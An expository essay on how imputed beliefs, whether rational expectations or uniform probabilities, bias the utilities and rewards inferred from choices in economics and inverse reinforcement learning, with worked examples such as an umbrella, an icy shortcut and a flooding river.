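# Assuming objective or uniform probabilities when inferring preferences from choices

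## What probabilities do models of choice assign to the chooser?

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from their choices, and since about 2000 computer scientists have done the same. A labour economist studies which job offers workers accept to learn how they value pay against other things. An engineer records expert drivers to learn what a self-driving car should aim for. In both cases, the choices depend on what people want and what they think will happen, but the data usually include only the choices, so the economist or engineer has to assume what people expected.

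A woman carries an umbrella to work under a grey sky. If carrying it is one unit of bother, a soaking would be *w* units, and she thinks rain has probability *p*, she should carry it whenever *p* times *w* is more than 1. If she thinks rain is as likely as not and *w* is 4, the product is 2. If she gives rain one chance in ten but is wearing a suit that a soaking would ruin, so that *w* is 20, the product is again 2. She takes the umbrella by the same margin in both cases, so her choice doesn't reveal which combination of belief and preference she has. People face the same ambiguity when they interpret the behaviour of others. When Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), asked subjects to explain a character's choice of restaurant, common explanations included both preferences and false beliefs.

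Call the woman the chooser, and call whoever wants to learn her preferences (an economist, a program, a robot) the observer.

### Expected utility and softmax choice

The usual way to combine belief and desire is expected utility. The chooser considers what might be true, gives each possibility a probability, and scores an action by averaging the utilities it could bring, weighted by those probabilities:

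$$EU(a)=\sum_x q(x)\,u(a,x)$$

Here *a* is an action, *x* is a possible state of the world, *u*(*a*,*x*) is how much the chooser likes the result of doing *a* when *x* holds, and *q*(*x*) is her subjective probability of *x*. Economists often justify maximising expected utility by the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, but Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that those axioms do not restrict the content of beliefs. A person can satisfy all of them and be badly wrong about the odds. The observer cannot see *q*, but the observer's model needs a value for it. The value the model uses is the imputed probability.

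People also vary. The same person in the same situation takes the umbrella on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday, and a model in which the best action always wins would fail at the first such inconsistency. Most models therefore assume softmax choice, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value to the chooser:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{\exp\{EU(a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_b \exp\{EU(b)/\sigma\}}$$

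The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The number σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is near zero, the chooser almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. With σ equal to 1, carrying the umbrella has a value of −1 and leaving it a value of −2, so she carries it on about 73 per cent of such mornings. This is true of both versions of her, because both put the value of leaving it at −2. From a year of identical mornings, the observer could learn the product of *p* and *w* but not the value of either factor.

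Choices alone also cannot determine σ, because doubling σ and every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set σ to 1, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, and read the utilities in units of noise.

### Choices made in sequence

Many decisions have delayed consequences. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such decisions with a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a reward *r*(*s*,*a*) for taking an action in a state, a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the dynamics *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), the probability of reaching each next state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

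*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is a famous example from economics. It studies Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. The dynamics are the miles a bus adds each month and the reset to zero when its engine is replaced. The rewards are all costs, either running costs that grow with mileage or the price of a rebuilt engine, which averaged roughly 7,500 to 9,500 dollars depending on the type of bus. Rust used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses to infer the costs as Zurcher saw them, including the loss of customer goodwill from breakdowns, which isn't recorded in any ledger.

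Part of that cost has the same form as the umbrella problem. Rust wrote the running cost at a given mileage as the cost of ordinary maintenance plus the probability of an unexpected failure multiplied by its cost. He had no data on breakdowns, so he could not estimate the parts separately and estimated only the total.

To choose well in an MDP the chooser has to put a value on the future. Write *Q*(*s*,*a*) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on sensibly afterwards, and *V*(*s*) for the value of being in state *s* before deciding. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the standard model then consists of three lines:

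$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{b}\exp\{Q(s,b)/\sigma\}}$$

The first line adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action might lead to. The last line is softmax choice again, with *Q* in place of expected utility; π(*a*|*s*), the policy, is the probability of each action in each state. The middle line gives the value of a state. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, that value is the *Q* of the best action. The soft Bellman equation, which consists of the first two lines, replaces that maximum with a smooth version that is a little higher. If two actions are worth 2 and 1 and σ is 1, the state is worth about 2.31 rather than 2, because the second action sometimes turns out to be better and the chooser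 can switch to it.

The definitions are circular, since *Q* depends on *V* and *V* on *Q*. A computer can solve them by starting from any guess and recalculating until the values stop changing. A discount factor β below 1 guarantees that they converge to a single solution. When β is zero, the future has no effect and the model reduces to the one-shot softmax model.

The chooser's beliefs about what an action will lead to enter these equations only through the *p* in the first line. She plans with the dynamics she believes in, called her internal dynamics model, and the equations describe her behaviour when *p* is that model. An observer who uses a different *p* will generally need a different *r* to reproduce the same choices, so a mistake about her beliefs will generally cause an error in the recovered reward.

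Economists and machine learning researchers came to these equations separately. Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices call their models dynamic discrete choice (DDC). The corresponding task in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue the same reward. The two fields have different aims. An economist may want to know how Danes would buy cars under a tax rate that Denmark has never tried. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn which routes travellers like and recommend better ones.

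Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) use nearly the same equations, but they differ mainly in why choices look random. In DDC, the chooser always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the chooser sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, averaging over them gives exactly the softmax formula. In maximum-entropy IRL, the chooser randomises on purpose, because the model adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a given reward function produces the same policy in both models when the shocks have a mean of zero and a scale of 1, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. In that case, no amount of data on states and actions would let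 an observer distinguish the two models. The shocks are more believable as an account of people, since Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

The match does not hold for every IRL method. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, combines softmax choice with the ordinary Bellman equation, so it models a chooser who makes random errors but plans as if she will make none in the future.

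### Rational expectations and true dynamics

Economists usually fill in the missing beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the chooser's probabilities equal the true ones given what the chooser can observe. For example, a commuter with rational expectations knows how often it rains on mornings that look like this one, but not whether it will rain today.

The bus study shows why the assumption is so convenient. The economist already needs mileage records to describe the state, and the same records show how far buses travel in a month. Caltech's *Lecture notes* on Rust's model sort each gain in mileage into one of three bands (under 5,000 miles, 5,000 to 10,000, and above) and estimate the probability of each before estimating the cost parameters. Rust describes the model's parameters as specifying, among other things, Zurcher's *expectations* of future mileage, although the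 figures come from odometers. This assumes that Zurcher's expectations matched the estimated probabilities, which Rust supports by noting that he had over twenty years of experience in which to learn. As Manski puts it, once the observer has settled the beliefs in this way, only preferences remain to infer.

In IRL, the same substitution tends to be part of the problem statement. In Stuart Russell's 1998 formulation, which Choi and Kim (2011) quote at the start of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, the task is to find the reward function given the agent's behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment. Later authors start from an "MDP\R", an MDP with the reward removed but the world's dynamics kept. It is a further assumption that the demonstrator (the field's word for the chooser) planned with the same dynamics, and Reddy, Dragan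 and Levine (2018) observe in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that earlier work routinely makes it.

Engineers have a practical reason to take the probabilities as given and infer the reward. Choi and Kim remark that engineers who can see the true state can get transition probabilities fairly easily by counting events, but have no comparable method for the reward. Their example is a spoken dialogue system. The probabilities come from a collection of conversations in which a hidden person stood in for the machine, but experts have to adjust by hand the balance between finishing the conversation successfully and the penalty for asking another question.

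Some newer IRL methods, called "model-free", don't specify the dynamics. They use recorded transitions (a state, an action, and the state that followed) directly in the estimation, which helps when the state is unwieldy, such as the text of a chapter in a serial novel. As Rawat and Rust point out, these methods still assume that the chooser has rational expectations, because they use what happened next in place of what the chooser expected to happen next.

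### Uniform imputation

Counting transitions is harder to rely on when the chooser cannot see the state she is in. The model for such cases is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the chooser gets only clues and acts on a belief *b*, a set of probabilities over the hidden states. A POMDP adds to the MDP a list of possible clues *z*, the probability *O*(*z*|*s′*,*a*) of each clue in each state, and a starting belief *b*₀ that the chooser holds before any clue arrives. After an action and a clue, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

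$$b'(s')=\frac{O(z|s',a)\sum_s p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{P(z|b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the clue was likely, and the denominator, the overall probability of the clue, makes the new beliefs add up to one. Suppose a man's keys are either in a drawer or in his coat, and he hears a rattle from the coat, a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. If he first thought the two places equally likely, he now gives the coat a probability of 80 per cent, but if he first gave it 10 per cent, he now gives it about 31 per cent.

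The observer therefore has to supply a starting belief as well. In Choi and Kim's definition, *b*₀ is both the true distribution of starting states and the agent's initial belief, so the agent's initial probabilities are correct by definition. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describe two versions of the resulting method. In one, the learning program receives the expert's whole policy. In the other, it receives the prior belief and the expert's observations and actions, and uses them to reconstruct the expert's belief at each step.

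A one-off situation may have no recorded frequency to use as a probability. For example, nobody has recorded where a particular man's keys were on a hundred similar mornings. A common default is uniform imputation, which assumes that the chooser thought every listed possibility equally likely and so gives each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n*. This needs no data, but the result depends on how the modeller lists the possibilities. Listing "rain" and "dry" gives rain a probability of 1/2, while listing "downpour", "drizzle" and "dry" gives it 2/3.

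Game theorists also assume uniform probabilities when the unknown is what other people will do. In level-k models, as *S Equilibrium* (2023) summarises them, a level-0 player picks among the available moves with equal probability, a level-1 player makes the best reply to that random play, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. The textbook case is the beauty contest, a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and names 33, while a level-2 player expects 33 and names 22. The predictions for all higher levels therefore depend on the assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly, which *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) reports that almost every study of this kind made.

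*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) explicitly distinguishes how level-0 players act from how other players believe they act, though modellers often assume the two agree. Only the belief is a probability the model assigns to the player, and it affects how the observer interprets the player's choice. A guess of 33 fits someone who reasons one step from an average of 50 and, equally well, someone who reasons two steps from an average of 75.

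Convenience also plays a large part in how these models specify level-0 players. *M Equilibrium* (2018) says that these players either randomise or make some "non-strategic" choice, if such a choice is easy to identify. For example, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) studied a game in which players receive whatever sum they request, plus a large bonus for requesting exactly one shekel less than their opponent. They assumed that level-0 players make the naive move and request the maximum. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) assumed that level-0 players in a hide-and-seek game favour conspicuous positions such as the leftmost. Attempts to measure level-0 play directly have not settled whether a uniform distribution describes it well. Of two attempts reviewed in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, one found no significant departure from equal probabilities and the other found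 one.

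## How does a wrong probability become a wrong utility?

An observer who attributes the wrong probabilities to a chooser can often still reproduce every choice the chooser makes, because an error in the inferred utility offsets the error in the probabilities. The size of the utility error follows from simple algebra.

### A single choice

From here on, a hat marks anything the observer assumes or infers. The chooser gives state *x* the probability *q*(*x*), and the observer imputes *q̂*(*x*). Her behaviour depends only on the sums of *q*(*x*)*u*(*a*,*x*) over the possible states. A different utility function therefore fits equally well if it produces the same sums when the observer's probabilities replace hers. This one does:

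$$\hat u(a,x)=\frac{q(x)}{\hat q(x)}\,u(a,x)$$

When the observer averages *û* over states using *q̂*, the two *q̂*s cancel and leave *q* times *u*. Every action has the same expected utility as it had for the chooser, so softmax choice gives the same probabilities. The observer must not rule out a state that the chooser thinks possible, because the formula for *û* would then divide by zero. If the chooser thinks a state is twice as likely as the observer supposes, the observer will conclude that she cares twice as much about what happens in it.

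Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, covers the case with two states, and one of his examples is a party supporter asked about the next election. Suppose she gives her candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning and the observer assumes 50. The observer then recovers 1.4 times her true utility for anything she receives if the candidate wins, and 0.6 times her true utility for anything she receives if the candidate loses. Her bets make her look like someone who enjoys money more when her party is in power. Some people may really be like that, and their bets would look the same. *The shape of incomplete preferences* makes the general point that scaling utility up in some states and down in others affects choices exactly as a change in beliefs does.

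Under uniform imputation *q̂*(*x*) is 1/*n*, and the formula becomes

$$\hat u(a,x)=n\,q(x)\,u(a,x)$$

Since *n* is the same for every state, the recovered utility is the true utility weighted by the chooser's own probabilities, so it reflects her entire belief. For the woman with the umbrella, an observer who gives rain a probability of 1/2 will infer that a soaking has a disutility of 2*pw*, which is 4. That is correct if she thinks rain is as likely as not, but only a fifth of the true disutility if she gives rain one chance in ten and is wearing the good suit. If it really rains on 20 in 100 mornings like this one, an observer who assumes rational expectations will infer a disutility of 10 in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

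### A gamble on money

The formula lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Economists who study gambles usually assume instead that 40 dollars is worth the same to someone whether or not a particular horse has won, and they draw one curve that relates money to utility. A mistake about the person's beliefs then changes the shape of that curve.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing, and she thinks the gamble has a 0.4 chance of paying. If we set *u*(0) to 0 and *u*(100) to 1, the gamble's expected utility for her is 0.4, so *u*(40) must also be 0.4. Her utility then follows a straight line through 0, 40 and 100, which makes her risk neutral, meaning she cares only about the average payment.

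In fact the gamble pays with probability 0.6. An observer who assumes the true chance will set *u*(40) to 0.6, well above the line, because she appears to give up an average of 60 for a certain 40. An observer who assumes 0.5 will set *u*(40) to 0.5. Both conclude that she is averse to risk, when she was only pessimistic about the odds. If she had been optimistic and thought the chance was 0.7, she would have demanded 70 for the gamble, and an observer who knew the true odds would have wrongly concluded that she likes risk.

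The difference matters when she faces odds she knows. If a fair coin decides the gamble, she values it at 50. The observer who imputed 0.5 will predict 40, because that was her price for a gamble the observer took to be an even chance. The observer who imputed 0.6 has to assume a shape for the rest of the utility curve before making a prediction. A common choice is a power function, *u*(*x*) = (*x*/100)^α. If *u*(40) = 0.6, α is about 0.56, and this observer will predict that she values the coin toss at 29.

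Asking her about more gambles may not expose the mistake. If the observer halves the prize to 50, she will accept 20 for the gamble, as the power curve predicts. If the observer keeps the prize at 100 and varies the odds, each answer adds a point, and some rising curve will pass through all the points as long as she asks for more when the true odds are better.

In finance, a wrong assumption about preferences can likewise lead to wrong conclusions about beliefs. Some analysts try to infer investors' expectations from asset prices, which requires an assumption about the investors' attitude to risk. *Misspecified Recovery* (2014) considers an analyst who wrongly sets the investors' risk-aversion parameter to 1. If the true parameter is higher, the inferred probabilities are too high for states in which the investors' prospects are poor, so cautious investors look pessimistic.

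### Choices with later consequences

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) warned that a wrong model of the dynamics in a Markov decision process can make the estimated reward wrong. The softmax choice equations give the exact form of the error.

Softmax choice and the soft value of a state together imply that σ log π(*a*|*s*) equals *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). Writing out *Q* and rearranging gives the reward:

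$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here *p* is the chooser's internal dynamics model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this formula also works in reverse. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, any dynamics, and any list of values *V* for the states. The formula then yields the only reward for which that policy is optimal (in the softmax sense) and those values are correct. So the observer can keep the chooser's policy and her *V*, replace *p* with the imputed dynamics *p̂*, and obtain a reward *r̂* that reproduces her behaviour perfectly. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

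$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\left[\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')-\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The bracket contains the average value of the next state under the chooser's dynamics, minus its average value under the imputed dynamics. If she expects an action to lead to a better state than the observer thinks she expects, the observer will infer that she likes the action itself, and if she expects a worse one, that she dislikes it. Other choices of *V* give other rewards that fit equally well, a problem that exists even when the observer is right about her beliefs.

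The error disappears when β is zero or when the states that she and the observer disagree about are equally valuable to her. It can be large when she is patient, because differences between states then accumulate over many periods. With β at 0.99, a state that gives one more unit of reward every period forever is worth 100 units more. If she overestimates her chance of reaching it by one percentage point, and the observer assumes she uses the true probability, the error in the inferred reward is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or about one unit, which is as large as the state's advantage in one period.

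Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid it moves on wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Given two short paths to compare, the person prefers the one that goes left. In one of the models they examine, people judge a path by how good each move is compared with the best available one. An observer who uses this model, knows that the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the person knows it too will infer a large reward for moving left. A robot that pursues this reward will try to move left from the leftmost cell and stay there instead of reaching the treasure. The formula above gives the same kind of error. The person expects the move to end near the treasure, where *V* is high, but the observer's dynamics leave the robot at the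 wall, so the observer attributes the difference in value to a reward for moving left.

### The icy shortcut

A driver can take a safe road, worth 8 to him, or an icy shortcut, worth 10 if he gets through and 0 if he doesn't. He has no feelings about ice itself. His true chance of getting through is 0.9, but he thinks it is 0.6, so he values the shortcut at 6 and, with σ equal to 1, takes it on 12 per cent of trips.

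Two observers know what the outcomes are worth to him and want to learn how he feels about driving on ice. From the 12 per cent, both work out that the shortcut must be worth 6 to him in total. The rational-expectations observer calculates that a 0.9 chance of 10 is worth 9, and infers a reward of −3 for ice. The uniform observer gives success and failure equal chances, values the gamble at 5, and infers a reward of +1. So one thinks that he dislikes ice and the other that he rather enjoys it. The bias formula gives the same figures, since (0.6 − 0.9) × 10 is −3 and (0.6 − 0.5) × 10 is +1. (The trip is short, so β is 1.)

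Then the driver learns the true odds. The shortcut is now worth 9 to him, and he takes it 73 per cent of the time. The rational-expectations observer still predicts 12 per cent, having assumed that he already knew the odds. If people already have correct beliefs, news that only corrects beliefs can't change what they do, so this observer would advise the council that publishing accident figures is a waste of money. The uniform observer expects the driver's probability to move from 0.5 to 0.9, adds the enjoyment of ice wrongly attributed to him, and predicts 88 per cent.

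Other changes affect the two predictions differently. The table shows the share of trips on which the driver takes the shortcut and the share each observer would predict.

| Situation | Driver | Rational-expectations observer | Uniform observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first observed | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| A toll makes the safe road worth 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Getting through is worth 12, beliefs unchanged | 31% | 45% | 27% |
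| He learns the true odds | 73% | 12% | 88% |
| The council grits the shortcut, and he knows he will get through | 88% | 27% | 95% |

Both observers predict the effect of the toll correctly. The toll lowers the value of the safe road by a known amount whatever happens on the ice, so the errors in belief and reward still cancel. They no longer cancel when the value of getting through increases, because that increase is weighted by the probability of success, and each observer assumes a different probability.

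Economists have found a similar pattern when the data can't determine one part of the payoff and they fix it at some value, typically zero. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, this doesn't bias predictions of what happens when a known amount is added to profits, but it does bias predictions of what happens when transition probabilities or the discount factor change. With several players, even the first kind of prediction can be wrong. A toll, for example, also changes which road other drivers take, and each driver's best choice depends on what the others do, much as it depends on the weather.

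The recovered reward can also lead a machine to make bad choices on the driver's behalf. Suppose the driver is now the passenger in a self-driving car that uses the true odds and the recovered reward of −3. The car will value the shortcut at 6 and avoid it, although the shortcut is worth 9 to the passenger and the safe road only 8. If the car uses the recovered reward of +1 instead, it will take the shortcut, which is the right choice, but only by luck. When the chance of getting through drops to 0.75, the car will value the shortcut at 8.5 and take it again, whereas the passenger would value it at 7.5 and prefer the safe road if he knew the odds.

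### Why a good fit gives no warning

The record of past trips doesn't favour either observer, because both models give the shortcut a 12 per cent chance on every trip and so assign the data the same likelihood. Both would also pass the common check of fitting a model to half the data and testing it on the rest, because the driver held the same mistaken belief throughout. A longer record makes matters worse in one respect, since the margin of error around the rational-expectations observer's estimate of −3 shrinks towards zero.

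The theorem by Cao and colleagues extends this to any number of states and actions, so some reward will fit the policy perfectly whatever dynamics the observer assumes. Rawat and Rust point out an extreme case, in which the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the chooser takes it. With σ at 1, every state then has a value of zero, so it makes no difference where an action leads. This reward fits the policy perfectly and satisfies the soft Bellman equation, but an observer who used it would predict that the driver keeps to 12 per cent however icy or clear the road becomes.

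A perfect fit is enough for someone who only wants to imitate the chooser in the same setting, but most economists also want to predict choices when the setting changes. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a rule estimated under the old policy predicts behaviour poorly under the new one. Cao and colleagues cite this argument to explain why finding any reward that matches past behaviour is often not enough, because only the rewards that people really face support predictions in a changed environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic without separating preferences from dynamics. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside, where traffic follows different probabilities.

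Predicting how people will respond to a policy requires knowing how their beliefs will change, as well as their true preferences. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) models how a tax affects household spending. If households have rational expectations, the tax cuts spending by about 9 per cent, and a large part of the fall comes from changed beliefs about the future. If they have adaptive expectations, which adjust to past experience, the fall is about 6 per cent. A researcher who assumed rational expectations when households' expectations were adaptive would overstate the effect of the tax by about half, even with every other parameter right.

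Researchers can check whether a prediction stays the same across all the models that fit the data equally well. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that if a prediction varies among these models, the data cannot settle it for every possible truth. According to the paper, a result is ill-posed if a researcher picks one of the models by convention and reports its prediction as though the data had singled it out. The paper is concerned with normalisations, such as fixing one payoff at zero, but the same reasoning applies to imputed beliefs. In the driver's case, the prediction about the toll is the same across the models, but the prediction about his learning the odds varies.

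### Rewards with only a few features

So far the observer has been free to give every action in every state its own reward. Researchers usually have too little data for that, and write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as travel time and tolls. The weights θ are then all that remains to estimate. Rawat and Rust set out how this turns the problem into something close to an ordinary regression. The part of an action's value that comes from the features is

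$$Q_r(s,a)=\sum_k\theta_k R_k(s,a)$$

where *R*ₖ(*s*,*a*) is the discounted total of feature *k* that the chooser can expect after taking action *a*. These totals serve as the explanatory variables, and the observer has to calculate them from the imputed dynamics. If the dynamics are wrong, the observer has mismeasured the explanatory variables before estimating anything. A second term, for the value of future random shocks, has the same problem.

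Suppose that on some days the driver's shortcut is a gravel track instead of the icy road. He gets through with probability 0.9 on either, but he judges the gravel correctly, so he takes it 73 per cent of the time. The rational-expectations observer now uses a reward with one feature, getting through by a shortcut, and estimates its weight, whose true value is 10. The two shortcuts are the same in this model, so the observer has to predict the same rate for both. If a quarter of the trips offer the icy road, its best prediction is the overall average, 58 per cent. This gives an estimated weight of 9.2, so the driver seems to care a little less about saving time than he does.

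If the observer already knows that the weight is 10 and estimates only the noise, σ comes to about 3.2 instead of 1. The driver looks erratic, although his behaviour is no noisier than before and follows from his beliefs. Reddy and colleagues note that IRL models commonly treat a departure from the best action as random noise or as a known bias in planning. In a grid simulation, they tested a standard IRL method on demonstrations from users with false beliefs about the effects of their actions. The method could not learn the users' reward while it assumed that the users planned with the real dynamics.

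An imperfect fit also makes the estimate depend on which choices the observer sees. If half of the driver's trips offer the icy road instead of a quarter, the estimated weight falls from 9.2 to 8.6, though neither his preferences nor his beliefs have changed. Many popular IRL algorithms fit their weights by maximum likelihood, as *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes, and this method allows larger errors on rare choices to reduce errors on common ones. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, action A has a reward of 0 and action B a reward of 0.5, but the observer mostly sees comparisons in which A ends in a state with good prospects and B in one with poor prospects. People choose A, so an observer whose model ignores the future infers that A has the higher reward. By choosing which comparisons to show, an experimenter could produce almost any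 ranking of the actions, even if everyone's beliefs about the future were correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

An advantage of a restricted reward is that it can make the mistake visible. An observer who separates the driver's trips by road will see rates of 73 and 12 per cent, where the model predicts 58 for both. The obvious repair is to add a feature for ice. The estimate for ice is then −3, the weight on getting through returns to 10, and σ returns to 1. The model now fits both roads perfectly, but it represents the driver's false belief as a dislike of ice.

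## Can choices alone separate beliefs from utilities?

The observer could mistake the driver's false belief for a dislike of ice because the driver's trips were the only evidence. Savage's 1954 theorem seems to avoid this problem, since it derives a person's probabilities from her preferences alone.

Savage imagined someone who ranks every possible act, where an act specifies what she would get in each state of the world. *Context-dependent Utilities* summarises his theorem: if her ranking obeys his postulates, it determines a unique probability for every event, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities come from her preferences between bets. For example, if she is indifferent between getting 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow and getting 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row, her probability of rain is 1/4. This assumes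 that 100 dollars is worth as much to her when it rains as when it doesn't.

### State-dependent utility

Suppose she owns a house by a river. She thinks the river has one chance in three of flooding this winter, and a dollar will be worth twice as much to her if it does, because she will have repairs to pay for. A ticket that pays in a flood is worth 1/3 × 2, or 2/3, for each dollar of the prize. A ticket that pays if a coin lands heads is also worth 2/3, because it pays half the time and a dollar is worth 4/3 to her on average. She is indifferent between the tickets, so Savage's method puts her probability of a flood at 1/2.

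She hasn't broken any of the postulates. She prefers 100 dollars to 50 whether or not the river floods, and she prefers betting on the same events whatever the size of the prize, as they require. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) traces much confusion to the similar names of two conditions. Savage's postulates require state-independent preferences, meaning that she ranks the prizes in the same order in every state. The probability he derives from her choices is her real one only if she also has state-independent utility, meaning that each prize is worth the same amount to her in every state. As Tsakas notes, choices can show whether some state-independent utility fits her behaviour, but not whether she actually has that utility.

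The economist Jacques Drèze studied such cases from the early 1960s. In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated the problem with currencies. In a simplified version with two states, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen next month. A trader is indifferent between a dollar paid only at the first rate and a dollar paid only at the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates, she thinks them equally likely. Given the exchange rates, she is also indifferent between 100 yen paid only at the first rate and 150 yen paid only at the second. If a yen is worth the same to her at both rates, her probability of the first rate is 0.6. Her choices satisfy the postulates in either currency, so the observer's estimate of her belief depends on which currency the observer uses to describe the prizes.

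The difference between Savage's number and the driver's actual belief shows when her beliefs change, as it did when she learned the true odds. One reply is that this does no harm, because the number predicts her bets and nobody needs more. According to *Belief identification by proxy*, early decision theorists did want only to predict choices and to put the definition of subjective probability on a sound footing. But applied researchers later took the same number to be what people actually believe, and almost every method for measuring beliefs with bets still measures it.

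Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* drops the requirement that preferences be the same in every event. The probabilities are then no longer unique, but the paper offers an economic reason for treating one set as the person's own.

### Responses to evidence

Watching how someone reacts to new information doesn't help separate her beliefs from her utilities. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the test result is more likely in sick people than in healthy ones. She may think that half her patients are sick and that missing a sick one is as bad as treating a healthy one, or that one in ten is sick and that missing a sick one is nine times as bad. Bayes' rule multiplies her starting odds by the strength of the evidence, so her decision on a given test result depends only on the starting odds times the relative loss. That product is 1 in both cases, so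 she makes the same decision about every patient, whatever the test.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, shows how general this is. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under some technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. Multiplying all the losses in one state by nine leaves the same rules admissible, because it doesn't change which rule does better in that state. The doctor's rule is therefore still optimal under the new losses, but with a different prior. In the same way, any admissible rule fits many combinations of priors and losses.

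### Counting the unknowns

Savage assumed that the observer could see a ranking of every act, but a record of behaviour in a Markov decision process contains far less information. With |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, a policy supplies |*S*|(|*A*|−1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. Rawat and Rust compare this with the much larger number of unknowns that produce the policy.

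With ten states and three actions, the policy supplies 20 numbers, but there are 301 unknowns: 30 rewards, 270 transition probabilities (nine for each of the 30 pairs of state and action) and a discount factor. If the observer assumes the dynamics and the discount factor, 30 unknown rewards remain, still ten too many. The convention of fixing one payoff, usually at zero, removes the extra ten if it is applied to one action in each state. In a study of people reading serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, for example, a reader who gives up the story gets zero from then on. If the observer knows the rewards instead, 270 transition probabilities remain unknown, so even complete knowledge of what someone wants would not reveal what she expects without some restriction on her beliefs.

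### Reward shaping

The ten surplus rewards have a simple interpretation. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

The new reward adds an amount for the state the chooser expects to enter and subtracts an amount for the state she is leaving. On any path, each added amount cancels against the amount subtracted at the next step, leaving only the amount subtracted for the starting state. That amount is the same whatever she does, so her policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell described this in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping, and used it to give learning programs hints without changing what they should finally do. These are the same rewards that other choices of *V* gave in the earlier formula, and they all explain her choices equally well.

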